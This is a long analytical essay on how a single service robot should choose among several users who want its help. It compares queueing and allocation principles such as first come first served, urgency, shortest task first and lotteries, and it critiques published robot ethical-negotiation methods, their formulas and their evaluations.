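John and Millum also argue that serving people in order of arrival spreads waiting evenly. In their example, one kidney becomes available each day and two new patients each need one. If they are served in order, the first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients swap places, the total is still nine days, but the third now waits 3 days and the fifth none. The waits are less even, because the squared differences from the average add up to 9.5 instead of 5.5.

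This result depends on every patient needing one kidney and on waiting being equally bad for each. Robot tasks differ in length, which reverses the result in the four-person example. The squared differences are about 217 when the robot serves people in order of arrival and about 147 when it does the shortest task first, so order of arrival makes people wait longer overall and spreads the waiting less evenly.

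To apply first come, first served, the robot needs to know only when each person asked, but somebody has to decide which moment counts. John and Millum note that in intensive care, the first patient could be the first to fall ill, reach the hospital or get a diagnosis. For a robot, the first user could be the first to open the app, come within range of its cameras or speak. The choice can change who goes first, since D may have set out before A but arrived last because the lift was slow.

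Persad and colleagues consider "first come, first served" flawed because in practice it favours people who hear about things early, travel quickly and can queue without losing work or worrying about childcare. John and Millum reply that such problems are neither universal nor inevitable, and that rich patients can game lotteries too, by joining transplant lists in several places. In their example of a fair queue, inpatients each have a button for non-urgent help and nurses come in the order of the calls, so nobody gains by walking fast. That would be a reasonable model for a robot on a hospital ward, but not for one on a station concourse, where some people have the app and others have to find the robot.

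Serving people out of order can upset those who are overtaken, even when there are good reasons for it. Larson (1987), in *Perspectives on Queues*, defines "social injustice" in a queue as a violation of first in, first out, and suggests that it can infuriate customers. Larson, an operations researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the paper speculative and based it partly on personal experiences, so it is better as a source of ideas than as proof. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported his view that customers tend to remember only the times they were overtaken, which he called "slips", and not the times they overtook someone else, which he called "skips".

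In the four-person example, serving people in order of arrival causes no slips. Serving the shortest task first causes three, all suffered by A. Serving D first also causes three, but each of the other people suffers only one, and that may be easier to accept. Serving the earliest deadline first causes four.

A rule based on arrival times doesn't have to favour whoever arrived first. In *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, Filleul and Racine (2025) discuss a proposal by Haustein and Jox that a mental health centre should adopt "last come, first served". Filleul and Racine find the proposal original but object to experts deducing such rules from principles. If a robot followed this rule, people would learn to cancel their requests and ask again.

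### Urgency

Waiting harms some people more than others, and an urgency rule sends the robot where delay would do the most harm. Persad and colleagues reject the medical version, treating the sickest first, as inherently flawed. If livers are always scarce, giving one to today's sickest patient ignores another who will be just as sick next year, when there may be none left. The principle seems to rest on the assumption that scarcity is temporary and the second patient's turn will come.

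That assumption usually holds for a robot. C can go first and the others will still get their turn within the half-hour, so the main objection to urgency is much weaker. Persad and colleagues themselves list temporary scarcity as the situation in which treating the sickest first makes sense. The objection applies again if urgent requests arrive faster than the robot can handle them. B would then wait all afternoon, and adding another robot would help the hospital more than improving the rule.

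To apply the rule, the robot has to know when each person's need becomes critical, what will happen if help comes late, and whether they are telling the truth. A deadline provides only part of this information. C's 8 minutes may be the time left before the café closes, while A, who gave no deadline, may be in pain. Appearances can also mislead. In Ng's imagined concourse, an urgency-first robot helps a distressed person who has lost a wallet before a tourist who wants directions. If the tourist's train leaves in four minutes, the robot has probably chosen wrongly, because it could see the other person's distress but didn't know when the train was leaving.

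People also have an incentive to exaggerate their need. According to Persad and colleagues, some transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were to get them organs. In ordinary queues, customers who cut in usually claim urgency, and *Cutting in Line* uses a mathematical model to work out when others will let them. People who meet face to face can at least judge an excuse and remember who lied. If a robot accepts every claim of urgency, users will soon make such claims routinely. A hospital could limit this by having the robot take deadlines from the appointment system, which would serve C well if the scan is real but would miss a visitor who suddenly feels faint.

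### Priority to the vulnerable

There are two different reasons for putting D first. Waiting may be worse for D than for the others, in which case the rule is a rough way of ranking people by urgency. Or D may already be at a disadvantage, in a building full of heavy doors and slow lifts, and going first makes up for some of it. Persad and colleagues call giving preference to the worst-off prioritarianism. They note that people disagree about whether the worst-off are those who lack something now, the only group a robot could try to favour, or those who have had less over their whole lives.

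A robot that puts the most vulnerable user first would need to know who is vulnerable. A wheelchair is easy to see, but heart failure, chronic pain and early dementia are not, so a robot that relies on its cameras will favour people with visible conditions. Asking users to declare their conditions would miss people who keep their health private.

The four-person example shows how the rule can go wrong even when the robot correctly identifies the vulnerable person. D is seated and has half an hour to spare. Putting D first makes C 20 minutes late and adds 8 minutes to everyone else's wait, while D gains only an earlier finish. Meanwhile, A may be on crutches. From the label "wheelchair user", the robot can infer something about how D moves but very little about how badly D needs to be next.

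Because a physical queue can be a barrier to people with impaired mobility, John and Millum suggest letting them move ahead or replacing the line with a virtual one. If D can call the robot from the ward entrance, D no longer loses time on the way to it, and the hospital doesn't have to rank its visitors. Moving ahead is the better remedy when waiting itself hurts, as it does for someone who can't stand for long.

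Categories like these can also turn into judgements of worth. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines partly by patients' social worth and whether they had dependants, and critics attacked the policy for favouring parents and churchgoers. A disposition such as "give precedence to people with a small child" looks uncomfortably similar to that policy. It is easier to defend on the grounds that small children can't wait for the bathroom than on the grounds that parents matter more.

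### Shortest task first

Doing the shortest task first minimises total waiting. Suppose a task of *p* minutes comes directly before a shorter one of *q* minutes. If the robot swaps them, the person with the shorter task waits *p* minutes less and the other waits *q* minutes more, while nobody else's wait changes. The total falls by *p* − *q*. Any order with a longer task directly before a shorter one can therefore be improved, so the total is lowest when the tasks run from shortest to longest. In the example, moving B ahead of A shortens B's wait by 12 minutes and lengthens A's by 3.

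It seems churlish of A to refuse, and many people in a shop would let B go first without being asked. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare describe supermarket express lanes as "deemed fair" as long as customers keep within the limits. The slides also include a Milwaukee newspaper story about a customer who attacked another with a knife for having too many items. Robots will meet people who ask for "just two minutes" and then want to go somewhere else. Letting the shorter task go first requires a good estimate of how long each task will take, and it rewards anyone who understates theirs or splits a long task into several short ones.

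The rule works badly for A, whom it leaves until the end. If someone with a 3-minute errand turned up every 3 minutes, A would never get the robot at all, and the average wait would still look excellent. Slow walkers like Bob would lose out more gradually. The average also doesn't measure how people experience waiting. Larson argued that a wait twice as long needn't be twice as bad, which makes the average less important than managers assume. Being last also matters, and under this rule A stays last however many people arrive. *Last-Place Aversion in Queues*, which combines observation in a grocery store with four online studies, found that people in last place were less satisfied and more likely to give up.

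Efficiency can sometimes justify unfairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He thinks tossing a coin would be the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five because the greater good overrides fairness. Saving A and B a total of 9 minutes is a much smaller good, but the unfairness to A is also small if it happens once. It becomes harder to excuse each time it happens to the same person.

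### Drawing lots

The case for a lottery comes largely from John Broome's essay "Fairness" (1990), which set out the idea of satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to some bread can have half each, but one robot can't serve two people at once if they need to go to different floors. Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* that, for indivisible goods, Broome proposes a weighted lottery as a substitute for satisfying the claims themselves. If A's claim is twice as strong as B's, A gets two chances in three and B gets one, so each receives a chance in proportion to their claim even though only one gets the robot.

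Fairness in this sense is about how people fare compared with each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that fairness is perfectly achieved if everyone gets the same quantity of a good, even "none at all". A hospital could therefore be perfectly fair to A, B, C and D by switching the robot off. Any reason to help them must come from something other than fairness, such as the good that helping does, which is why Broome allows other considerations to outweigh fairness.

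An unweighted lottery requires only a list of who is asking and a random number. Persad and colleagues credit lotteries with being quick and hard to corrupt, and call them insufficient but not flawed. A weighted lottery needs more information, because somebody has to decide how much stronger one user's claim is than another's, such as twice as strong rather than one and a half times. A robot with information that good could usually just serve the user with the stronger claim.

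The total wait for the four people in the example averages 42 minutes over all possible draws, slightly less than under order of arrival. But C is on time only if drawn first, or second after B, which happens in one draw out of three. It would be hard to tell someone who missed a scan that the robot went to collect B's newspaper because of a random draw.

John and Millum think that order of arrival can be as fair as a lottery when nobody could have predicted who would come first, since it then gives people equal chances too. It is also more practical, because a lottery needs a batch of people to draw from. Their example is a bakery that makes customers wait for a draw every twenty minutes. Saunders (2008) points out in *The equality of lotteries* that a "natural" lottery may be biased, which is a reason to hold a proper draw instead. If young and fast people usually reach the robot first,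 order of arrival doesn't give everyone equal chances. Lotteries seem most useful for real ties, such as when a lift opens and several people with similar needs call out together. The robot should then show them the draw, since they have no other way of knowing that it was random.

### Combining the rules

Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle covers everything that matters, and the same is true for a robot in a hospital corridor. A hospital could reasonably start from order of arrival, move someone up if they would otherwise miss something important, let a very short errand go ahead of a long one, and draw lots for ties. In the example, C would go first, followed by B, A and D. The total wait is 33 minutes, C has 3 minutes to spare and D is still on time. D's 20-minute wait is acceptable if D is comfortable, but if D is uncomfortable, that is a good reason to change the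 order.

A combined rule is harder to explain than a queue, and someone has to decide when each exception applies. "Something important" could include a scan and exclude a trip to the café, but it's unclear whether it includes a last visit before the ward closes for the night. Although the hospital can't list every such case, it can publish the order in which the robot applies its criteria, so that A at least learns why two people went ahead.

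### The person the robot is already helping

In the cases so far, the robot has been free. If it is already walking with A when C calls, it has to decide whether to stop, and there are good reasons to treat A's claim as stronger than that of someone next in line. A person in a queue loses time when someone else goes first, but a person the robot abandons may also get lost, become upset or lose the benefit of the time already spent. By setting off with A, the robot has also made a more definite commitment than it makes to someone waiting in line.

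Suppose A's 12-minute task has 8 minutes left when C makes the request, again for 5 minutes of help to be completed within 8. If the robot finishes with A first, C's task is done 5 minutes late. If it leaves at once, C's task is done on time and A's is delayed by 5 minutes plus the time the robot takes to return. If A's task has to start over, the 5-minute delay becomes 9. If A's task has only 2 minutes left, the robot can finish it and still complete C's after 7 minutes, so there is no conflict. A robot should therefore consider how much of the current task is left and how long the newcomer can wait, as well as the relative importance of the two people.

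Persad and colleagues report that some doctors favour order of arrival in intensive care because it spares them from taking a respirator away from one patient to give it to another. Fleck and Murphy (2018), in *First Come, First Served in the Intensive Care Unit*, argue that even admission to intensive care is not guaranteed in itself. John and Millum cite them for the view that a patient should keep a bed until their prospects fall far enough below those of others who could use it.

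The reluctance to take away a respirator applies only partly to service robots. Stopping a robot that is carrying A's suitcase does little harm if the suitcase is safe and the robot comes back. Leaving a blind visitor halfway down an unfamiliar corridor is dangerous, and a robot should do it only if staff can take over or the visitor is willing to wait somewhere safe. A robot also needs some threshold for interruptions, because if a slightly stronger claim were always enough, it could keep switching tasks and finish none of them.

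A's claim should get extra weight according to how much worse off the interruption would leave A, not merely because A met the robot first. If A is sitting comfortably and the robot has only just begun to move, A loses almost nothing by being interrupted and is in nearly the same position as the next person in line.

### When the same person keeps waiting

John and Millum deny that waiting time matters in itself, but on their account someone the robot has passed over three times can still have a better claim than a newcomer. Waiting is often unpleasant, a need can get worse, and distributing waiting evenly has some value in itself. John and Millum also distinguish between using only a person's place in the queue and using how long the person has waited. The American system for allocating kidneys uses the length of the wait, giving patients points in proportion to their time on the list.

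A robot could do the same. Suppose it serves the shortest task first but subtracts half a minute from a task's length for every minute its owner has waited. After A has waited 18 minutes, A's 12-minute task counts as 3 minutes, so a newcomer with a 3-minute errand no longer goes ahead. The half-minute is arbitrary. A larger figure brings the robot closer to serving people in order of arrival, and a smaller one leaves A waiting longer.

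*Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) discusses a subtler version of the problem that arises with lotteries. Suppose two sailors fall overboard, there is one buoy, and a draw decides who gets it. Before the captain can throw it, two more fall in. If he draws again between the winner and the two newcomers with equal chances, each newcomer has one chance in three, but the original two had only one in six each because they needed to win twice. Gerard Vong would include all four in the new draw with equal chances, but then the first winner gets nothing for having won. Le Blevennec prefers a suggestion of Broome's, which gives the winner half the chances in the second draw and each newcomer a quarter. This gives everyone one chance in four overall, and the first result still counts.

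Losing the first draw is terrible at sea but needn't be in a hospital, where the robot will be free again in ten minutes. On Broome's view, losing alone doesn't strengthen someone's claim next time, because a fair draw has already given the claim its substitute satisfaction. But someone who always faces three rivals on equal terms has about a one in eighteen chance of losing ten draws in a row, and by then they will have waited much longer than anyone else. That wait is a reason to improve their chances, even though each draw was fair.

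Ng's robot tells the tourist, "I'll return to you next." If a third person then arrives with a slightly more urgent request, that promise adds to the claim the tourist already has from their place in the queue, because it led them to stay. A deployer that lets its robot say this should make sure the robot keeps the promise except in an emergency, or have it say something more cautious.

A rule can also defer the same person on different days. Under shortest task first, an outpatient who walks slowly may wait a few minutes longer on every visit, and no single day's record would show it. John and Millum make a similar point about choosing people alphabetically, which may be fair once but always favours the same names when repeated. To correct for each person's repeated delays, the robot would have to recognise returning patients and record how long each had waited. A hospital that doesn't want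 it to keep such records can compare average waits for slow and fast walkers, and change the rule if the slow walkers keep waiting longer.

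## How can one robot negotiate between its users' ethical preferences?

Every rule considered so far comes from the deployer and applies whatever the users think of it. Reichert and colleagues propose that the robot should first consult the ethical preferences of the two users who want its help, and use a fixed rule only if negotiation fails. They call the method self-negotiation because a single robot bargains for both users, making an offer on behalf of one and judging it by the values of the other. The method currently exists as formulas and software for a simulated robot, and no member of the public has used it.

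### Turning a profile into a score

The robot needs to know each user's ethical profile, with its ranks from 1 to 5, and their user status, a list of conditions that are either true or false at that moment, such as being in a hurry or having a small child along. A person can rank the same disposition differently in different contexts, for instance in an airport and in a shopping centre. In the shopping centre example, Alice and Bob give these ranks.

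| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| people with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| people in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| people with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| people with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

Designers decide in advance which dispositions each goal, such as guiding someone to the bathroom, can affect. This set is the goal's ethical implication. When a request arrives, the robot keeps only the dispositions that match one of the user's true conditions, which leaves "small child" and "urgency" for Alice and "elderly" for Bob. It then adds up their ranks to get the ethical impact:

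*impact* = sum of *rank(d, C)* over every remaining disposition *d* in context *C*

The robot can do this sum with either user's ranks. With Bob's ranks, as in the earlier example, Alice's case scores 8 and Bob's scores 4. With Alice's ranks, her case scores 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's scores 2, so the result favours Alice either way.

### Offers, refusals and the fallback

The robot uses an alternating-offer protocol instead of simply comparing these totals. In this standard format for automated bargaining, two sides take turns to propose and respond. An offer consists of a user's goal and some of their true conditions. The first offer discloses one condition, the second two, and so on. The interrupting user always starts as the sender and the active user as the receiver.

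The receiver's side weighs the conditions disclosed so far against the receiver's complete case, using the receiver's ranks for both:

*U* = *impact*(sender's offer) − *impact*(receiver's complete case)

Let *i* be the number of conditions in the offer and *n* the number of offers the receiver could make, which is the number of conditions true of them. The rule is then:

- If *U* is greater than 0, accept. The sender gets the robot.
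- If *U* is 0 or less and *i* is less than *n*, reject. The two swap roles and the receiver makes a counter-offer.
- Otherwise, quit.

When Bob interrupts Alice, the robot first offers his age. Under Alice's ranks, this offer scores 2 against 7, and because she has two conditions, the robot rejects it and makes an offer for her. If the robot discloses the child, the scores under Bob's ranks are 5 against 4, so his side accepts and Alice keeps the robot.

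A tie counts as a refusal, since *U* must be above 0. If the negotiation ends without agreement, the robot uses its default, such as order of arrival.

### Whose ranks decide?

Reichert and colleagues describe an agreement as the outcome that both users would consider the most ethical. Their formula doesn't guarantee such an outcome, because acceptance depends only on the receiver's ranks. The cases from here through the discussion of added ranks are invented, and their results were calculated by hand from the published formula.

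Suppose Grace and Hugo each have one condition and the fallback is order of arrival. Their views about who should go first can combine in four ways. The last two columns give the person the robot serves.

| Grace's ranks favour | Hugo's ranks favour | If Grace interrupts Hugo | If Hugo interrupts Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Grace | Grace | Grace |
| Hugo | Hugo | Hugo | Hugo |
| Grace | Hugo | Hugo | Hugo's request waits; Grace |
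| Hugo | Grace | Grace | Hugo |

In every row, the robot serves whoever the active user's ranks favour, regardless of the interrupting user's ranks. With this fallback, the outcome in these cases depends only on whether the active user would give way. The interrupting user's ranks can matter when people have several conditions and both would give way, because the first offer that is good enough decides the outcome. They can also matter if the deployer picks a different fallback.

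In the last row, Grace has crowd anxiety, Hugo is disabled, and they defer to each other. Each ranks the other's condition at 5 and their own at 2. As a result, whoever interrupts gets the robot. If Hugo has it and Grace interrupts, her offer beats his by 5 to 2 under his ranks, so she gets it, although he would keep it under hers. The same happens in reverse if Grace has the robot and Hugo interrupts.

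Hugo, now waiting, can ask again and get the robot back, and then Grace can do the same. Unless something limits repeated requests, two considerate people could send the robot back and forth until one of them walks off. This is worse than when two people both say "after you" at a door, because they soon sort it out and it may not matter much who goes first.

Reichert and colleagues suggest that a future version could give the interrupting user a small initial disadvantage if the active user is less willing to be interrupted, for example because their task is nearly done. To stop Grace and Hugo, the disadvantage would have to be at least 3 points on a scale where the highest rank is 5. A disadvantage that large would conflict with their aim that such practical factors influence decisions only slightly.

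### When the order of disclosure matters

Suppose, in the Alice and Bob example, that Alice interrupts Bob instead. The result then depends on which of her conditions the robot discloses first. If it discloses the child first, her offer scores 5 against 4 by Bob's ranks, and she wins. If it discloses her urgency first, she scores 3 against 4. Bob has only one condition, so *i* and *n* are both 1, the talks end, and he keeps the robot under the fallback. He keeps it even though Alice's conditions together score twice his by his own ranks, and Alice's ranks also favour her.

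This result depends on reading the formula literally. In their prose, Reichert and colleagues write that a user quits when they have no further conditions to reveal. On that reading, Bob can make a counter-offer because he hasn't yet revealed his age. Alice's side rejects it, 2 against 7, and the robot then discloses the child as well as the urgency. Bob's side accepts, 8 against 4. The only difference between the two versions is that the printed formula has "less than" where the prose seems to need "less than or equal to".

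*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from the same line of work, avoids the problem. It discloses conditions in order of rank, highest first, so Alice's child would come before her urgency. It also lets a side that has run out of conditions send an "empty offer", which keeps the negotiation open until the other side has finished. The 2026 description of self-negotiation leaves out the empty offer and doesn't specify which condition comes first.

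It isn't obvious why a single robot should disclose its users' circumstances to itself in stages. Between two robots, gradual disclosure keeps some of each person's circumstances from the other side, but a single robot already has both complete lists. Since no rank in the example is below 1, adding a condition can only raise a score, so comparing the complete cases at once would find every agreement that the stepwise talks find and some that they miss. Reichert and colleagues argue that the stages allow incremental reasoning and make decisions easier to explain. An engineer reading the log might well find a short exchange easier to follow than a comparison of long lists, but that doesn't justify letting the stages change the decision, since the robot could present it in stages afterward.

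### Three users in a circle

The published method handles two users at a time. For three or more, Reichert and colleagues propose running several two-way negotiations and combining the results under a policy that they leave for future work. That policy can't simply pick the user who beats every other user, because there may be no such user.

Iris is elderly, Karim has a small child and Lena has a health condition. They rank these three conditions as follows.

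| Give precedence to | Iris | Karim | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| elderly people | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| people with a small child | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| people with health conditions | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Karim would give way to Iris, 5 against 3, but she wouldn't give way to him, so Iris beats Karim. In the same way, Karim beats Lena and Lena beats Iris.

If the robot compares two users at a time and eliminates the loser, the result depends on which pair it compares first. If it starts with Iris and Karim, Iris wins but then loses to Lena. Whichever pair goes first, the third person gets the robot. If the three keep interrupting one another, someone can always take the robot from whoever has it, and nobody reaches their destination.

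Adding the three users' ranks doesn't help either, because each condition gets the same total, 9. A lottery would be a reasonable way to choose. But the robot would have to detect the circle before drawing lots, and a program that only compares the active user with the latest arrival won't detect it.

### What adding up ranks does

Several weak conditions can outweigh one strong one. Alice ranks health conditions highest, at 5, and urgency and crowd anxiety at 3 each. If she had the robot because of a health condition, and was interrupted by a shopper who was in a hurry and anxious in crowds, the shopper would score 6 to her 5 and the robot could leave her.

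That might be what Alice wants, since two moderate problems can be worse than one serious one. But she may only have meant to put the conditions in order, and an order doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose she had given health conditions 5, small children 3, urgency and crowd anxiety 2 each, and elderly and disabled people 1 each. Her order would be the same, but the shopper would score 4 against 5 and Alice would keep the robot. Reichert and colleagues formally define a profile as an ordering of dispositions, but their arithmetic also depends on how far apart the dispositions are.

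Memon, Scoccia and colleagues considered several ways of weighing principles in a short 2023 paper that sketched ethical negotiation between self-driving cars competing for a hospital parking space. A "more qualitative" tactic gives priority to the most important principles, while a "more quantitative" one respects as many as possible. If a robot applied the qualitative tactic strictly, Alice's health condition would outweigh any number of less important conditions. This protects what she cares about most, but because each condition is simply true or false, her hay fever would count as much as another person's heart failure, and she would take priority over an elderly, disabled man in a hurry.

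Adding ranks also makes the total depend on which categories are listed. A man with bad knees might count as elderly, disabled and having a health condition, which comes to 9 with Alice's ranks, even though he has one main difficulty. Designers could reduce this overcounting by merging overlapping categories. Memon and colleagues' system partly addresses it by counting a disposition only once, even if two conditions trigger it.

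### Is the method utilitarian?

Reichert and colleagues describe their utility function as inspired by utilitarianism, which they summarise as promoting the greatest good for the greatest number. It somewhat resembles utilitarianism because the robot adds up numbers and prefers the larger total, and each user's ranks apply to everyone alike.

But the numbers don't measure good or harm. A rank shows how much priority Bob gives to a category of people. It doesn't show how much Alice would suffer by waiting, which a utilitarian would want to know first, and it stays the same whether she would wait thirty seconds or twenty minutes.

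The robot also never adds the users' totals together. Suppose the active user ranks their own condition 3 and the interrupting user's 2, while the interrupting user ranks the active user's condition 1 and their own 5. Neither would give way, so the active user keeps the robot under the fallback. If the ranks did measure good, a utilitarian calculation would give the robot to the interrupting user, because the combined total would be 7 for serving that user and 4 for serving the active user.

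The method looks more like a rule of consent, in which the robot leaves a person only if that person's declared values support leaving. Such a rule has much in its favour, particularly given the harm that abandoning someone halfway can do, but it needs a different defence from the utilitarian one. Reichert and colleagues claim only that utilitarianism inspired the system, and they say that it doesn't commit users to a single ethical theory.

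### Ninety correct answers

To test the method, Reichert and colleagues put a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in front of two rooms. Each room stood for one user's request, so the room the robot drove to showed its decision. They invented 10 users with different conditions and preferences, which gives 45 pairs. Either user in a pair could interrupt the other, so there were 90 cases. They used the users' profiles and statuses to work out by hand what should happen in each case, and the software's decision matched theirs every time.

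A match with the answer key shows that the program does what its designers expected. This is worth checking because the program repeatedly swaps roles and data between two users, which gives it many chances to mix them up. But a match doesn't show that the decision was good. The answer key comes from the same profiles and the same idea of how to compare them, so a bad rule would also score 90 out of 90 if the programmers implemented it correctly. Learning whether people would endorse the decisions would require asking people who hadn't seen the formula.

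The test also found that each of the 45 pairs reached the same outcome whichever user interrupted. That is reassuring for those pairs, but the example of Grace and Hugo shows that it isn't true of the method in general, so the sample evidently contained nobody like them. The sample may also have contained no pair for whom the order of disclosure mattered, or the software may implement the method as described in the prose rather than the printed formula.

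Pairs in which neither user would give way raise another puzzle. Under first come, first served, reversing the users' roles changes who gets the robot, so either there were no such pairs or "the same outcome" means that the talks ended without agreement both times. Reichert and colleagues don't report how many pairs failed to agree.

Speed doesn't seem to be a problem. Separate tests, run on a laptop without the simulated building, used randomly generated ranks. Users had between 10 and 100 dispositions, and between 10 and 100 per cent of the conditions were true. Most decisions took between about 1 and 1.6 seconds. Starting the software components for the interrupting user took about 1 second of that, so the bargaining itself was quick even with far more dispositions than anyone would want to fill in.

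### Two robots at the lift

RobEthiChor, the earlier system, ran on real robots, though the users were again invented. Two TurtleBot 4 robots, each acting for one person, negotiated over a shared resource, such as a narrow hospital corridor or an airport lift with room for only one wheelchair and its robot. They were deciding only who would go first, so neither robot had to abandon its user's goal.

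Memon and colleagues wrote descriptions of 10 people and gave them ranks for 17 dispositions in an airport and a hospital. They ran each of the 45 pairs four times per setting, and repeated runs of a pair always came out the same. The robots agreed for 35 pairs (77.8 per cent) in the airport and 33 (73.3 per cent) in the hospital. For the other 10 pairs in the airport and 12 in the hospital, neither person's ranks supported giving way. In such cases, the design calls for built-in rules such as first come, first served.

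In roughly a quarter of cases, the users' ethical preferences don't settle the conflict, and the robot follows the deployer's default. This can happen without any malfunction, because two people can each sincerely believe that their own circumstances matter more. The exact share is weak evidence about real users, though, because it depends on characters that the researchers made up. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no profiles from real people, and that a scale of 1 to 5 may have reduced the number of agreements by keeping the scores close together.

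One of Memon and colleagues' pairs shows how close the scores can be. In this pair, Alice is a pregnant athlete with an injured leg and Bob is a 67-year-old retired teacher. They don't agree in the airport, but Alice wins in the hospital. Memon and colleagues attribute this to Bob's willingness to prioritize injured people and people with medical needs.

Their published ranks suggest a different explanation. If each condition triggers the disposition that it most plainly fits, Alice's complete case in the hospital scores 14 with Bob's ranks, and his own scores 13. Both users are injured and have medical needs and emotional distress, so those three conditions add the same amount to each side. The difference comes from Alice's pregnancy (3) and crowd stress (1) against Bob's age (1) and the fact that he isn't a native speaker (2). Crowd stress is the condition of Alice's that Bob ranks lowest,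 but without it the scores would tie and his side would refuse to give way. Alice's side would then give way to him, because with her ranks his complete case would score 16 and hers 14.

A reader of the official explanation would think that Bob yielded to the woman because she was injured. But by this calculation he yielded by one point, because she was also uncomfortable in crowds. A robot that explains its decisions should report the conditions that made the difference and leave out those that both users share.

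The robots took 0.67 seconds on average to finish negotiating, and never more than 1.07 seconds. With 100 conditions, all of them true, the average rose to 11.5 seconds, largely because each extra round required sending messages over a network. Self-negotiation avoids those messages, which probably explains much of its speed advantage, although the tests aren't directly comparable because the TurtleBots used small onboard computers and the newer test used a laptop.

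### Where the ranks could come from

All of this assumes that the robot has a profile of each user. Profiles can come from registration forms, default values and users' feedback, but also from less direct sources. Memon and colleagues refer to earlier work that built them from surveys, product reviews and social media activity. A profile inferred from someone's product reviews would be a strange basis for deciding whether that person should wait for a lift.

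Asking people directly for ranks also has a weakness, because few people want to tell an app that disabled people deserve a 1. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) similarly object to some established questionnaires about values because words like "benevolence" already sound like the right answer. They prefer to ask what a person would do in an everyday situation and infer a moral disposition, meaning a tendency to choose a certain kind of action in a certain kind of setting. This is a broader sense of "disposition" than a ranked item in Alice's profile.

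Their model builds on an existing questionnaire with thirteen scenarios. In one, the trees in a private park have ripe fruit, the gate is open and nobody is around. The respondent says whether they would go in and take some, then scores four possible reasons from 1 to 5: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, social norms, and their own experience.

The designers of the questionnaire have already described each action on the same four scales. In the example, taking the fruit is (1, 4, 1, 3), meaning that it mainly has consequences for the person who takes it. The model then checks whether the respondent's reasons resemble this description. It takes the smaller number on each scale, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger numbers. A respondent who takes the fruit and gives the reasons (1, 5, 1, 5) gets

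(1 + 4 + 1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75

The example requires a result above 0.7, so the answer counts as consistent and the model records a disposition. Inconsistent answers produce none.

The check should catch people who click at random, but it can also discard thoughtful answers. Suppose a respondent would take the fruit to a food bank before it rots, and scores the reasons (5, 1, 1, 3). The result is 6 ÷ 13, or about 0.46, and the model discards the answer because the designers had a more selfish act in mind. Designers can loosen the threshold. Donati and colleagues also allow for individual descriptions of the actions, which might help, but they collected no data, so nobody yet knows how often the check would discard thoughtful answers.

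They also assume that people behave consistently in similar situations, but accept that small details matter. For example, someone who says "no" might say "yes" if the fruit is lying on the ground. A person who would help a clerk with a broken queue machine may therefore behave differently when the robot is leading them to a bathroom and a stranger wants it.

In one of Donati and colleagues' examples, which is close to the guide robot's problem, a digital assistant has to decide whether to swap its user's place in an electronic queue with that of a person in a wheelchair. It looks for a recorded disposition from a similar setting with similar options and makes the corresponding choice. This method doesn't require ranks for groups of people, but Reichert and colleagues' robot does, and Donati and colleagues don't offer a way to derive these ranks from dispositions.

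A questionnaire for the robot could instead describe pairs of users and ask who should go first. If each user has only one condition, the answers will put the conditions in order but won't show how far apart their ranks should be. To show that, the questionnaire has to include users with more than one condition. It could ask Alice whether someone with a health condition should wait for someone who is both in a hurry and anxious in crowds. If she says no, ranks of 5, 3 and 3 are wrong for a robot that adds them up, because 3 + 3 is more than 5.

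## What other methods can settle a conflict between users?

Self-negotiation works only with the considerations that its designers listed. Argumentation methods instead use the reasons people give for and against each option, and aggregation methods use numbers for how much each option is worth to each person. The evidence on both is mostly mathematics and computed examples.

### Weighing reasons

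*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that represents a disagreement as a graph. Each option and each reason is a point on the graph, and arrows show which options or other reasons each reason supports or attacks. Some reasons come from the users and others from the robot's observations, such as signs that somebody may fall.

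Every point has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its weight before the arrows take effect. Its final strength is its weight afterwards. All options get the same base score, so none has a head start. To find the final strength, the robot first subtracts the attacks from the support:

*E* = sum of the supporters' strengths − sum of the attackers' strengths

It then applies the quadratic energy formula:

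- If *E* is greater than 0, *strength* = *base* + (1 − *base*) × *E*² ÷ (1 + *E*²).
- If *E* is 0 or less, *strength* = *base* − *base* × *E*² ÷ (1 + *E*²).

Suppose an option has a base score of 0.5, one supporter with a strength of 0.8 and one attacker with a strength of 0.3. *E* is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and *E*² ÷ (1 + *E*²) is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2, so the option's score moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.6. If the supporter's strength is 0.4 and the attacker's is 0.9, *E* is −0.5, so the score moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 0 and ends at 0.4.

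The robot picks the option with the highest final strength. If options tie, the deployer has to choose another method, such as asking the users for more reasons or taking the most efficient option.

In the case study below, every reason that directly supports one option also attacks the other, so the option whose direct reasons add up to more always wins. The formula affects only the margin. This method therefore also decides by adding, but it adds up reasons instead of ranks.

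### Should the patient repeat the test?

In the case study, a robot takes older people through a frailty assessment, which includes tests of balance and walking. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver and patient may disagree about whether to repeat it. Civit and colleagues collected possible reasons in design sessions with healthcare professionals and patients, then computed what the robot would decide. They didn't test whether real caregivers and patients would accept the decisions.

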